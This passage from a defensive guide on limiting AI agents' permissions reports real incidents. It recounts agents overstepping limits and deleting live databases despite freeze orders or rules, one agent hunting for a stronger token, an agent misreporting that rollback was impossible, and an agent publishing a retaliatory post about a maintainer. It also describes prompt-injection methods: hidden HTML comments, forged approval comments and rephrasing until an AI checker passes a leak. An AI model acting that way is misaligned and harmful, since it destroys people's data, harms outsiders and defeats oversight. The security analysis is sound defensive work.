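Barring the agent from merging code is worthwhile because it stops the agent from merging a flawed module while nobody is watching. But a maintainer who trusts the agent's review may still merge the module, so the maintainer has to examine the code independently. Outside requests that change an instruction file need particular care, because the agent may have followed the attacker's instructions when reviewing them.

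GitHub can also require a maintainer's approval before an outsider's request starts any job. If the maintainer refuses, the agent never runs and none of these attacks can work, but approving the request exposes the agent to the same attacks as before.

### Hidden text on GitHub

GitInject's results don't show how often people attempt such attacks. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026), from the security company Radware and the Technion in Israel, searched for real attempts in about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments, and in the introductory pages (READMEs) of two million popular repositories.

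They searched for text that an agent receives but a person reading the page does not see. In issues, pull requests and comments, this meant HTML comments, which GitHub keeps in the raw text but never displays. About 4.9 million items contained some. Two language models narrowed these to 13,141, and the researchers then discarded 7,890 that consisted entirely of text from the projects' own templates. They reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and confirmed that 2,281 contained text addressed to AI agents or their tools:

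| Purpose of the hidden text | Items |
|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 |
| Steering what an agent writes, such as the language of its reviews | 374 |
| Restricting or identifying agents | 345 |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 |

The 43 attacks were about one in 3.3 million items. Nineteen tried to steal secrets, 16 tried to use the agent for some other job, and eight tried to forge its verdict, for instance by telling a triage agent that an issue had already passed its checks. Most were aimed at particular targets. Twenty-four addressed a specific agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's tools or output fields, which the attacker must have looked up in the workflow. Nineteen targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic.

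One account planted eleven of the 43 attacks in its own repositories, as bait for agents that came to fix the issues. Six others sent data to services that security researchers often use for testing, so some may have been research. Nakibly and Babo count these as attacks because the services can receive real secrets. They found four more attacks in READMEs, but these consisted of two texts, each in two copies of a repository.

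The true number of attempts is probably higher. The study excludes instructions in visible text, so it would miss an attack like the one Khan demonstrated in an issue's title. It also excludes instruction files, the most effective route in GitInject's tests. The low count is therefore no reason to leave an agent unprotected. Closing a malicious issue isn't enough, because agents can still read its text. In November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and unchanged, and only one of the attacked projects had removed the item.

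The study also shows that automated detection can be unreliable. The second language model labelled 1,019 of the items that reached manual review as attacks, but only 32 of them were. It classed the other 11 real attacks as attempts to steer an agent's writing. A team that relied on its labels would have investigated about 30 false alarms for each real attack it found, and missed about a quarter of the attacks.

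### Replaying the attacks

Nakibly and Babo next tested whether the 43 attacks would work on current models. For each attack, they gave the models the item's raw text and a short instruction to act as the kind of agent the attacker had targeted. The models could ask to run shell commands, read files, add labels and post comments, but the tools were imitations that only recorded the requests.

Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra never carried out a hidden instruction. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, carried out eight of the 43, one of them only partly. It followed four of the eight instructions to forge a verdict and four of the 19 to steal secrets. Seven of the eight successful attacks targeted triage agents. Projects are likely to choose small, cheap models for triage because the agent has to run on every new issue.

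Resisting the attacks sometimes kept the models from doing their task. Opus returned no answer for 22 of the 43 items and Sonnet for 16. Some of these refusals continued after the researchers removed the hidden text, so a triage agent using either model might ignore some issues. Each model gave only one response per item, so the test could not show whether an attack would succeed after several steps. Real workflows also have different prompts and protections, so eight out of 43 is not an estimate of how often these attacks succeed in practice.

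When the researchers removed all HTML comments, none of the five models performed any of the attackers' actions. GitHub already uses this defence for its Copilot cloud agent. But removing comments also deletes the messages that projects hide for their own agents, which made up two thirds of the confirmed items. The rate of such messages in new issues and pull requests rose about fivefold between June and September 2026.

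These messages also create a risk because anyone who can comment can imitate them. Some projects use hidden comments to assign tasks or to record that a change has passed review. Nakibly and Babo found 47 hidden comments, across ten projects, recording that a change was approved, was ready to merge or had skipped a check. They saw no attacker copy a project's real format, and they did not examine whether the projects' software checks who wrote a message. If the software doesn't, a stranger could approve a change by posting a comment in the right format.

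Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend that workflows remove hidden text from outsiders but keep what the project's own members and bots write. For anything that grants permission, they prefer a visible signal that only maintainers can set, such as a label or a status check. They also advise giving agents that read issues only the permissions they need, and never letting a model's verdict alone open a security gate.

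## Allowing publication on websites and public platforms

An agent that posts even one comment on a public issue is publishing. Outsiders can read the comment immediately, and search engines and archives may copy it before anyone deletes it. Readers treat a price, promise or accusation on a company's website as the company's own statement, even if an agent wrote it.

A web page can harm its visitors as well. A script in the page runs in each visitor's browser and can read what the visitor types into the page, including passwords and card numbers. A link can lead to a fake login page.

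An agent can also leak private data through plain text that it posts publicly. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which sets out the threat model for the company's Agentic Workflows, warns that a hijacked agent could encode secrets in public issues, pull requests and comments.

### GitLost

Agentic Workflows, which GitHub began previewing in February 2026, lets a team describe an automated job in ordinary language and have an agent carry it out in the build pipeline. In July, researchers at the company Noma Security showed that a stranger could make one of these agents publish a file from a private repository. Levi, in *GitLost*, lists the features of the workflow they attacked:

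- It started when an issue was assigned to someone.
- It gave the agent the issue's title and body.
- It let the agent post a comment in reply.
- It gave the agent read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

The researchers opened an issue in a public repository that looked like a sales executive's follow-up to a meeting. It included a request for a private file among routine questions. The agent fetched the READMEs of one public and one private repository and posted both in a public comment. The private README contained only a line of test text, according to mcp.directory's *GitLost*, but the agent could have posted anything its token allowed it to read.

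An attacker only needed to be able to open an issue, but a person or an automation then had to assign it. Levi writes that an automation assigned it, while mcp.directory reports that the researchers did. Maintainers who assign issues by hand may notice a strange one. Levi also writes that the attack worked with other triggers.

GitHub had built several protections into the product. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the agent never writes to GitHub directly. It places its proposed comment in a buffer, and a second AI agent checks it for leaked credentials, malicious code and policy violations. A separate job with write permission then posts whatever passes. The workflow's settings also limited the agent to one comment, and its token was read-only.

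These limits prevented the agent from altering the private repository or flooding the public one, but the one comment it was allowed to post could still contain private text. As mcp.directory points out, the settings controlled which action the agent could take and did not check whether the comment's text came from another repository. A scan for keys and tokens won't recognise a confidential document. The remaining protection was the judgement of AI models, which the researchers got past by trying different phrasings.

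### Whether GitLost is GitHub's flaw

Several developers objected that the researchers had caused the problem themselves by creating a token that covered private repositories and giving it to the agent. GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* supports part of this objection. Agentic workflows cannot read other repositories by default. To allow this, a team must create a personal access token and configure the workflow to use it. GitHub also acknowledges in its architecture document that its staged checks don't protect against tokens with the wrong permissions.

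In reply, mcp.directory argues that a demonstration has to create the conditions it tests. It also guesses that many organisations have a similar token, because one broad token is more convenient than many narrow ones. The guess is plausible but not based on a count of affected organisations.

The critics are right that a default installation was not exposed, but the case is still a useful warning because each permission looked modest. In an interview for *GitLost flaw lets attackers trick GitHub AI agent into leaking private repos*, Levi described a mismatch between the agent's permissions, which covered private repositories, and its input, which came from a public one. The comment gave the private data a way out, completing the lethal trifecta. An earlier leak through GitHub's MCP server followed the same pattern, and Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* credits Milanta and Beurer-Kellner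 with finding it.

### GitHub's response and the remedies

Noma informed GitHub before publishing, and SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that GitHub knew Noma was going to publish. Accounts of what GitHub did next conflict. The Next Web's *GitLost* reports that GitHub had not added a documentation note that Noma proposed, and had not answered questions from The Register, a technology news site. Forkast reports that GitHub updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration, but issued no security advisory, public statement or CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws). GitHub may have made the update after The Next Web's article.

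GitHub also appears to have added a technical control. A code change from 12 July, GitHub's *feat* (2026), lets teams opt out of default limits on moving data from private repositories to public places. The workflow's strict mode blocks a complete opt-out, though a team can still exempt particular tools. The change may not be a response to Noma's report, because it doesn't mention GitLost and GitHub had promised in March to add controls based on repositories' visibility.

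Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, found no CVE and no reported exploitation as of 7 September. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried the attack. Nakibly and Babo searched for hidden text, so they would not have found a visible request like this one.

The most reliable remedy is to keep private data away from any agent that answers the public. GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg*, the documentation for the gateway between the agent and its tools, describes a setting that limits the agent to reading public repositories or a named list of repositories. Since June 2026, teams have also been able to run these workflows with the pipeline's built-in token, according to GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026). This removes one reason to store a long-lived personal token where an agent might use it.

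GitHub can also filter what the agent reads according to who wrote it and who has reviewed it, as GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains. This filtering suits an agent that works for the maintainers, but it is less useful for one that answers strangers, because it would remove the questions the agent is supposed to answer. If an agent that answers strangers needs private information, it can draft its reply privately for a person to check and post.

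Restricting an agent's access token may not control where the agent can post. Haulos' *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* argues that credentials for GitHub Apps don't limit access to public repositories, so an agent holding one could leak data through a repository that the agent's owner never authorized. Some personal access tokens can also create new public repositories. A separate publishing job that can post to only one destination avoids both problems, provided the agent never holds the publishing credential.

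### WordPress.com's agent tools

Website platforms now offer agents similar powers. WordPress.com, a hosting service for websites, gave agents read-only access in October 2025 and write access on 20 March 2026. PPC Land's *WordPress.com write capabilities let AI agents edit your live site* counts 19 operations on six types of content:

| Content | Examples of what an agent can do | Default or confirmation | After deletion |
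|---|---|---|---|
| Posts and pages | Write, edit, publish, delete | New items start as drafts; the user confirms each action | In the trash for 30 days |
| Comments | Approve, delete | The user confirms each action | In the trash for 30 days |
| Media | Correct titles, captions and descriptions; delete | The user confirms each action | In the trash for 30 days |
| Categories and tags | Create, delete | An extra warning before deletion | Gone permanently |

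The six types don't include site templates or domain records. *WordPress.com gives AI agents write access to your site* (Webhosting.today, 2026) describes a default that saves new posts and pages as drafts. This default doesn't prevent agents from publishing, and WordPress.com's announcement, reposted by Allen as *Your AI agent can now create, edit, and manage content on WordPress.com*, advertises that they can "draft and publish blog posts". The default also doesn't protect pages that are already live.

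According to Webhosting.today, the agent describes each planned action and waits for the user to agree. A team should find out whether WordPress.com's server enforces this confirmation step or only the model's instructions require it, since text planted by an attacker might override those instructions. Pending comments are an obvious place to plant such text, because strangers write them and the agent may read them to decide which to approve.

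The account's role is a firmer limit. According to The Next Web (2026), WordPress.com gives the agent the same role as its user. A Contributor can write drafts but not publish them, while an Editor can create and edit posts but not change site settings. The site's owner can also switch each operation on or off, and an activity log records every action. If an agent only needs to write drafts, the team could give it a Contributor account and leave deletion switched off.

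Some tools require an account that can publish, even if the agent will only write drafts. The setup instructions for *WordPress Content Operations MCP server*, from the automation software company Workato, call for at least the Editor role. On a standard self-hosted WordPress site, an Editor can also put scripts in a post, whereas WordPress removes them from a Contributor's work. A buyer who wants only drafts should look for a tool that works with the Contributor role.

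### The matplotlib case

An agent can harm outsiders by what it publishes, even when it leaks nothing. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026), a note on Scott Shambaugh's post of the same name, describes one case. An account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request with a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library that Shambaugh helps maintain as a volunteer. Shambaugh closed it because the issue it addressed was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him.

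The post claimed that Shambaugh had rejected the code because he had decided AI agents weren't welcome, and accused him of "gatekeeping", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article*. The pull request, the reply and the post were all public. Whether a person or an AI agent decided to write the post is less certain. Willison judged from the account's profile and behaviour that it was an OpenClaw agent acting with considerable autonomy. But 404 Media called it only an "alleged" AI agent, noting that people had posed as agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

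The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to a copy of Shambaugh's follow-up post on Longterm Wiki, the operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The operator reported running the agent with OpenClaw on a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, and switching between models from several providers.

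This account gives the agent's general purpose, but it is anonymous and self-reported. That purpose and the timing of the post suggest that the agent chose to retaliate without being asked. However, a person might have proposed the post, or the agent's standing instructions might have encouraged it to argue with critics. If neither happened, the agent went well beyond its assigned scope.

The sandbox protected the operator's personal data, but not Shambaugh. Using several providers also meant no single company could see everything the agent was doing, which would have made abuse harder to spot. The operator left the agent running for six days after the post appeared and did not explain why. A limit on publishing would have helped whatever the cause. An agent that contributes code has to open pull requests, but it doesn't need a blog, and a person can read its replies before it posts them.

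The episode also produced a second false record, an article about it on the news site Ars Technica that contained invented quotations from Shambaugh. The site withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh suspects that the reporters' AI tool made them up because his blog blocks automated readers. In an earlier passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026), he worried about how later readers would interpret the agent's post. He thought a person might ask him about it or check the discussion on GitHub, but he was less sure what another AI agent would do.

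### A rule for each action

Suppose the online shop's team wants an agent to help run its website. The team could start with these rules:

| Action | Rule | Reason | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a draft | Allow, under an account that cannot publish | Only staff should see it | Discard the draft |
| Edit a live page | Let the agent edit a copy; a person compares the two and replaces the page | Visitors see a direct edit at once | Restore the previous version |
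| Publish a page or comment | A person reads the final text and publishes it | Outsiders may copy it or act on it | Take it down, post a correction and replace any leaked credentials |
| Change templates or scripts | Accept proposals only; a person reviews them and tests them on a private copy of the site | One change can run code on every page | Restore the last good version and clear stored copies |
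| Change domain records | Give the agent no access; a person makes any change it proposes | A change can redirect the whole site and its email | Restore the saved records and wait for old answers to expire |
| Delete | Allow moves to the trash only; a person handles permanent deletion | The page may have no other copy, and links to it will break | Restore from the trash or a separate backup |

Drafts aren't always private. On WordPress, an agent could leak data in a file attached to a draft, because an uploaded image normally has a public web address even before the post is published. Giving the agent the Contributor role avoids this because that role can't upload files by default, though a person then has to add the images. The team should also create a harmless test draft and check from a logged-out browser that it isn't visible.

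The person who publishes a page should check its links and underlying code as well as the displayed text, because a normal preview doesn't show hidden comments or every script. The software can help by removing scripts and listing each link's real destination. Claims about named people, prices and refunds need the most careful reading.

A shop that gets hundreds of routine questions a day may not have time to review every reply. The team could let the agent post without review if it chooses from a fixed set of approved replies and cannot read anything private. The worst likely result would then be an unhelpful answer. Any free text would still need review, even if the agent added only an order number.

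Templates and scripts need stricter controls than pages because an error or attack in them also affects the checkout. Restoring an old template stops a malicious script but can't recover card numbers the script has already sent out. The team would have to tell the affected customers, so it needs a record of when each version was live to identify them.

Browsers use domain records to find the server that hosts a site, and mail systems use them to find where to deliver its email. Someone who changes these records could receive password-reset messages for the company's other accounts. Other computers store copies of the records for a set time, so some visitors may keep reaching the wrong server after the team corrects the records. Before a planned change, a person can save the existing records and shorten that storage time.

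The agent should not be able to empty the trash or alter the backups. Deleted categories and tags on WordPress.com skip the trash, so the team should keep the agent's ability to delete them switched off. Anyone deleting them by hand should first export a list of the posts that use each one, since the site can't rebuild those links afterwards.

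## Granting credentials for databases and cloud services

To change a live database or cloud service, an agent presents a credential, usually a password or token, and the service allows any action the credential permits. In three widely reported failures between July 2025 and April 2026, agents had credentials that permitted too much, and no attacker was involved.

### Replit's agent and SaaStr's database

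In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with an agent from the online development platform Replit. The agent deleted the app's live database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

At the time, a Replit app used one database for both development and live customers, and SaaStr's team had not realised this. The connection the agent needed for building and testing therefore also let it delete live data. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters, but the platform could not enforce it.

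The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data by hand anyway. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups and a one-click restore, according to The Stack. SaaStr calls the agent's claim a lie but notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so the claim may have been a bad guess. Anyone in Lemkin's position should ask the platform what it can recover rather than rely on the agent's answer.

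### The AWS outage linked to Kiro

The Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, linked Amazon's coding agent Kiro to a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in mid-December 2025, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. One of the four said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening. The agent reportedly chose to "delete and re-create the environment", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

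Amazon disputes this account. It blames "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions), and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It says that the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. In the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

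The newspaper also reported an earlier outage involving another Amazon AI tool. In its statement, Amazon rejected as entirely false the claim that a second event affected AWS. The Decoder reports a narrower denial, that the event did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

None of these accounts mentions a written instruction that Kiro disobeyed, or any lost data. Amazon's statement gives no duration and doesn't address whether Kiro chose the deletion. The misconfigured role made the deletion possible but doesn't explain why anyone or anything attempted it. Amazon now requires peer review for production access, a remedy that works whether or not Kiro chose the deletion.

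### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the loss of the company's database and backups to 24 April 2026. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane. Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It searched for another token and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

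PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains at Railway, its hosting provider. Nobody at the company knew that the token could also delete storage volumes. The agent used it to delete the volume that held the live database and its backups.

Crane says both Cursor's standing instructions and the project's rules prohibited this kind of action. The rule the agent later quoted barred destructive or irreversible Git commands unless the user asked for them. Read strictly, the rule doesn't cover a request to a hosting provider.

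When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Models compose such explanations after the event, so this is weak evidence of why the agent acted. If the explanation is accurate, the agent made an honest mistake about the volume and also exceeded its scope, since nobody had asked it to delete anything.

Crane first restored a backup that was three months old. His customers had no record of bookings for people arriving to collect cars, so he helped them reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab writes on its behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer has all its data back. Railway had kept off-site copies in case of disaster, but the deletion made the backups appear unavailable.

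### A written rule does not remove a permission

At SaaStr and PocketOS, the harness put the written rule in the prompt, where it could influence the model's choice of action. When the model requested a deletion, the harness sent the service the operation and the credential, but not the rule. The service checked that the credential was valid and permitted the operation, then carried it out. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's interface treated the agent's call exactly as it would have treated one from a person's command line or a build pipeline.

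A rule in a prompt can only make an AI system less likely to send a destructive request. If the chance of such a request is *p* in each session, independently of other sessions, the chance of at least one over *n* sessions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With invented values of one in 10,000 for *p* and 5,000 sessions a year, that is about 39%, so a rule that works in nearly every session can still fail at least once during the year. If the credential doesn't permit deletion, a request to delete data only produces an error.

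Written rules are still useful for matters that permissions can't express, such as which of two safe methods to try first. But a team can usually enforce a prohibition through permissions. To freeze changes, for example, it can withdraw the agent's write credential until the freeze ends.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab answers that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, or to one environment of one project. He concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious, and that PocketOS ended up with a token that gave access to its whole account.

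The options Abdelwahab lists mostly limit where a token works. Only OAuth (a standard way for a user to let an application act on the user's behalf) limits what the application can do. Limiting the token to the staging environment would have protected the live database. But a token for changing the live site's domains has to work in production, and by his description it could presumably delete volumes there too. Anyone creating a token should therefore check both which resources it covers and which operations it allows on them.

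### Whose identity the agent uses

A team also has to decide whose name the agent acts under:

| Identity | What the service's log shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person's login | The person | The agent can do everything the person can, and revoking its access locks the person out |
| The agent's own account | The agent, but not who gave the order | Anyone who can instruct the agent can use all its permissions |
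| The agent's own account with the person's attached | Both | Each service has to support it |

Letting the AI system use a developer's own login is the easiest arrangement, because the credentials are already on the developer's machine. Amazon's remark about the engineer's permissions suggests that Kiro worked this way.

Giving the agent its own account lets the team restrict or disable it separately. It can also turn the agent into a confused deputy. Suppose the online shop gives its staff an agent whose account can read sales figures and salaries. A warehouse worker who isn't allowed to see salaries asks the agent for them. The agent's account has the right permission, so the database returns the salaries.

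When a request carries the identities of both the agent and the person, the database can restrict it to actions that both are allowed to take. The warehouse worker then can't use the agent to look up salaries. Likewise, an agent that isn't allowed to delete the database doesn't gain that ability when an administrator asks it for sales figures.

This protects against orders from the wrong person, but not against instructions in text that a stranger wrote. If an administrator and the agent can both issue refunds, an instruction hidden in a customer's complaint could still trigger one. Under the rule that David C passed on, the team would have to reduce the agent's permissions again before it opened the complaint. An agent that starts on a schedule isn't acting on a particular user's request, so the team has to give it an account with narrow permissions and name an owner.

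Railway's MCP server uses a form of the combined arrangement. A user logs in through the browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent can reach. The server also limits the agent to a fixed set of tools, but the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target. Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

### Short-lived tokens

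Someone had created PocketOS's token for an earlier job, and it had stayed in a file since then. If it had expired after an hour, it would have been useless to the agent that found it. Short lifetimes also make a stolen token less useful, unless the thief uses it immediately.

Token expiry does little to prevent misuse during the session. Crane reports that the deletion took nine seconds, so even a five-minute token leaves ample time for that. A team therefore needs narrow permissions as well as short token lifetimes.

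Issuing a new token usually requires a longer-lived credential. If the agent can read this credential, it can renew its own access indefinitely. The program that issues tokens should therefore run outside the agent's sandbox and refuse requests for broader permissions than the task's owner approved. Long tasks will sometimes outlast their tokens. Renewing tokens automatically during an active session, up to a fixed final limit, is safer than issuing tokens that last for weeks, which developers will be tempted to do.

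### Apiiro's study of saved approvals

Long-lived credentials also end up in unexpected places. When Claude Code asks to run a command and the developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves an approval rule in a settings file in the project folder. If the rule records the exact command, any password in the command is saved too. The agent can also rerun that command without asking.

In November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported how many of these files had become public. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* gives the counts:

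| What Apiiro searched | Distinct secrets | Where they were |
|---|---|---|
| 104,185 public copies of the settings file, in 103,617 repositories | 1,379 | 1,122 files |
| The same, plus older versions of the file, shared settings files and saved agent transcripts | 2,539 | 1,994 repositories |

About 1.1% of the current files contained a secret. That figure covers only files that became public, so it doesn't measure the proportion of Claude Code users who have exposed a password. More than a third of the 1,379 secrets gave direct access to a database. These included 379 database passwords and 122 keys with wide powers over databases at the hosting service Supabase. Another 23 secrets were keys for AWS. Most files belonged to individual developers, but 63 organisations were affected, and one file contained the owner's password for a medical-records database.

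Apiiro did not test whether the secrets still worked, so its totals may include some that did not. One organisation it notified confirmed that its key had been live. GitGuardian, another security company, covered a longer period, from January 2025 to 7 November 2026, and tested the credentials it found. According to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026), GitGuardian counted 31,088 distinct credentials from these files, of which 5,343, or about 17%, worked when detected. The monthly number fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October, and GitGuardian doesn't know why.

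Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that the harness tells Git to ignore the file when creating it. He concluded that people had created and committed the exposed copies by hand. Two findings count against this explanation. GitGuardian examined about 3,000 appearances and found every secret inside a rule in the exact form that the permission prompt writes. Apiiro's report, quoted in Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*, notes that the exclusion is stored on one developer's machine rather than in the project. It has no effect on copies of the project on other computers or on files already committed.

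The agent was often involved in publishing the secrets too. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories whose current files held secrets, Claude co-authored a commit that changed the file.

Secret scanners catch only some of the exposed credentials. Of the 1,122 files, gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog 643, and both missed 215. The scanners look mainly for the recognisable formats of service keys, and a database password in a command can look like any other word. Cherny recommended secret scanning and Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model approves most commands, but he agreed when a reader pointed out that the same exposure could occur in auto mode.

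Credentials also leak through other channels and files. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes an earlier search of about 46,500 npm packages by the security company Lakera. Lakera found Claude Code's settings file in 428 packages, and 33 of the files contained live credentials. GitGuardian separately counted 24,008 secrets in configuration files for MCP servers. Radware's *The New .env* examined keys that developers had pasted into instruction files. In two thirds of the repositories that leaked a key this way, the key appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation.

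GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* advises adding the settings file to the project's list of ignored files, which is included in the repository. A team can also make the server reject any push that adds the file. GitLab's version of this rule checks only newly added files, so the team has to remove existing copies first. Deleting a copy leaves the credential in the repository's history and in other people's clones, so the team must also replace the credential.

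Apiiro recommends that developers replace secrets in commands with environment variables that get their values from a secrets manager. This keeps the password out of the saved rule, but the agent's commands can normally still read the variables.

### Proxies that add the credential

A credential proxy is a program outside the sandbox that checks the agent's requests against a list of permitted actions and adds the key to those it forwards. It keeps the key from the agent only if the agent can't reach the key anywhere else. Microsoft (2026) found that, in a GitHub workflow, one of Claude Code's tools could read its own process's environment variables, which included the key for calling Claude. Anthropic blocked this in version 2.1.128. Storing the key in a separate process, under an account that the agent can't read, would have protected it even without that fix.

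A proxy that hides the key can still allow too much. If PocketOS had put its domain token behind a proxy that approved every request to Railway, the agent could have deleted the volume without seeing the token. Checking the web address wouldn't have helped, because Railway's interface receives many operations at a single address and the operation's name is in the body of the request. A proxy for such an interface has to read the body and permit only a short list of operations, which somebody has to update when the service changes.

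Some operations return other secrets. A request to show a service's settings, for example, may return the database password stored among them, and a request to create a token gives the agent a credential that works without the proxy. The list of permitted operations should exclude both. The proxy must also take the destination server from its own configuration. If the agent can name the server, a planted instruction can cause it to direct the request, with the key attached, to an attacker.

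Finally, an agent can bypass the proxy if it finds an old token and can connect to the service directly. The network rules should allow connections to the service only from the proxy. The proxy should also require each session to authenticate, since otherwise any program on the machine could use the proxy's access.

### Proposing a change and applying it

A team can avoid giving an agent write access to production by letting it propose changes but not apply them. The agent writes down the exact change, such as adding a column to a table. A person or an automated check reviews the change, and a separate job with its own credential applies it.

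Replit adopted this design after the SaaStr incident. Each app now has a development database, which the agent can change, and a production database, which it can't. According to Replit, the agent reads production data through a read-only copy that the platform keeps up to date. When the user publishes a new version, the platform lists the changes to the database's structure and flags any that could remove data. The user can test the app on a copy of the production database with these changes, and the platform applies them to the production database only after the user approves them.

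Publishing the agent's work can still destroy live data. If the agent renames a column in development and the user doesn't confirm the rename when publishing, the platform drops the old column and its contents. The replica keeps the agent from changing live data, but the agent can still read real customers' records there. The protection also covers only the database that Replit manages. If a developer has stored a password for an outside database among the app's secrets, the team has to limit what that password allows.

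Copying a database connection can also undo the separation. On Replit's older system, copying an app also copied its database address, so both apps changed the same data. Replit shut down the shared databases in June 2026.

This separation works only if the agent cannot use the applying job's credential and the job applies exactly the version that someone reviewed. An agent that can edit the proposal after approval can bypass the review. The job should also stop if the database has changed since the review, because a command that was harmless then may now delete new records. These safeguards slow down changes. A developer fixing an outage at night may need a colleague to apply a one-line change, so teams usually keep an emergency credential that people can use but the agent cannot.

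### Backups that the agent cannot delete

PocketOS had volume backups, but they disappeared with the volume. To prevent this, a team should store backups in a separate account that neither the agent nor the live application can log in to. The backup job should be able to add copies but not change or delete existing ones. The same restrictions should apply to any encryption key, since deleting it would make the backups unreadable.

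Many platforms also delay deletion. Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but deletions requested through its programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to the interface, and Tom's Hardware reports that it did so in the week of the incident. Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days.

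Delaying a database's deletion is useful, but it is a poor substitute for a backup. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday, and a small company that closed for the weekend could have missed a 48-hour window. A delay also doesn't help if the agent deletes rows inside the database or fills them with wrong values, because undoing those changes requires an earlier copy of the data.

### Narrowing a deployment agent's access

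Suppose the online shop's team has an agent that releases new versions and investigates failed releases. The hosting account contains the shop's staging and production environments, a separate site for wholesale customers, the domain records and the backups. The agent uses a permanent token for the whole account, stored in a file on the machine where it runs.

The team looks at a month of the agent's requests and finds that it deployed to staging, read logs and deployed to production. It then makes these changes:

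1. A proxy gives the agent access to staging only, for deploying and reading logs. The token behind it lasts an hour.
2. For production, the agent proposes a release. After a person approves it, a release job with its own credential deploys that exact version.
3. The shop's software gets a database account that can add and change orders but can't delete tables. Only the release job can change the database's structure.
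4. An hourly job copies the production database to a second cloud account, where nobody can delete a copy for 30 days. Two members of staff hold the credential for restoring it.
5. The team revokes the old token, checks that the hosting service now rejects it and removes it from the file.

The third change matters because an agent that can deploy code can also run it with the application's own credentials. If the agent could release unreviewed code to production, that code could delete the data no matter how limited the agent's own token was. The fifth change prevents a repeat of the PocketOS incident, in which the agent searched for a more powerful token when its own did not work.

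The agent's blast radius changes as follows:

| What an error or attack could reach | Account-wide token | Staging access and separate backups |
|---|---|---|
| Staging | Deletion | Deletion; the team rebuilds it |
| Production database | Immediate deletion | Damage only through a release that a person approved |
| Payment provider's live key | Disclosure | No access, because staging uses a test key |
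| Wholesale site and domain records | Deletion or redirection | No access |
| Backups | Deletion | No access |
| Orders lost if the production database disappears | Possibly all of them | About one hour's, if the latest copy restores correctly |

The comparison holds only if staging contains invented customer records. If the team copied the production database into it, the agent could still disclose every customer's address.

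The new arrangement takes more work to run because the team must manage several credentials instead of one and have a person available to approve each production release. If the shop releases ten times a day, waiting for approval may be too slow. The team could let the release job deploy small code changes automatically after they pass tests, while still requiring a person to approve any change to the database's structure. An unreviewed release could then corrupt orders, and the hourly copies would be the team's main protection.

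## Deciding which actions need approval

In the online shop's new arrangement, a person approves each production release. If the team also required approval for every command and web request, its developers would face a stream of prompts. People who face many prompts tend to stop reading them, a habit known as approval fatigue. The team therefore has to decide which actions a person should approve and what should check the rest.

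### Four arrangements and their costs

| Arrangement | Main cost | An attacker steers the agent | The agent makes an honest mistake | The agent exceeds its scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
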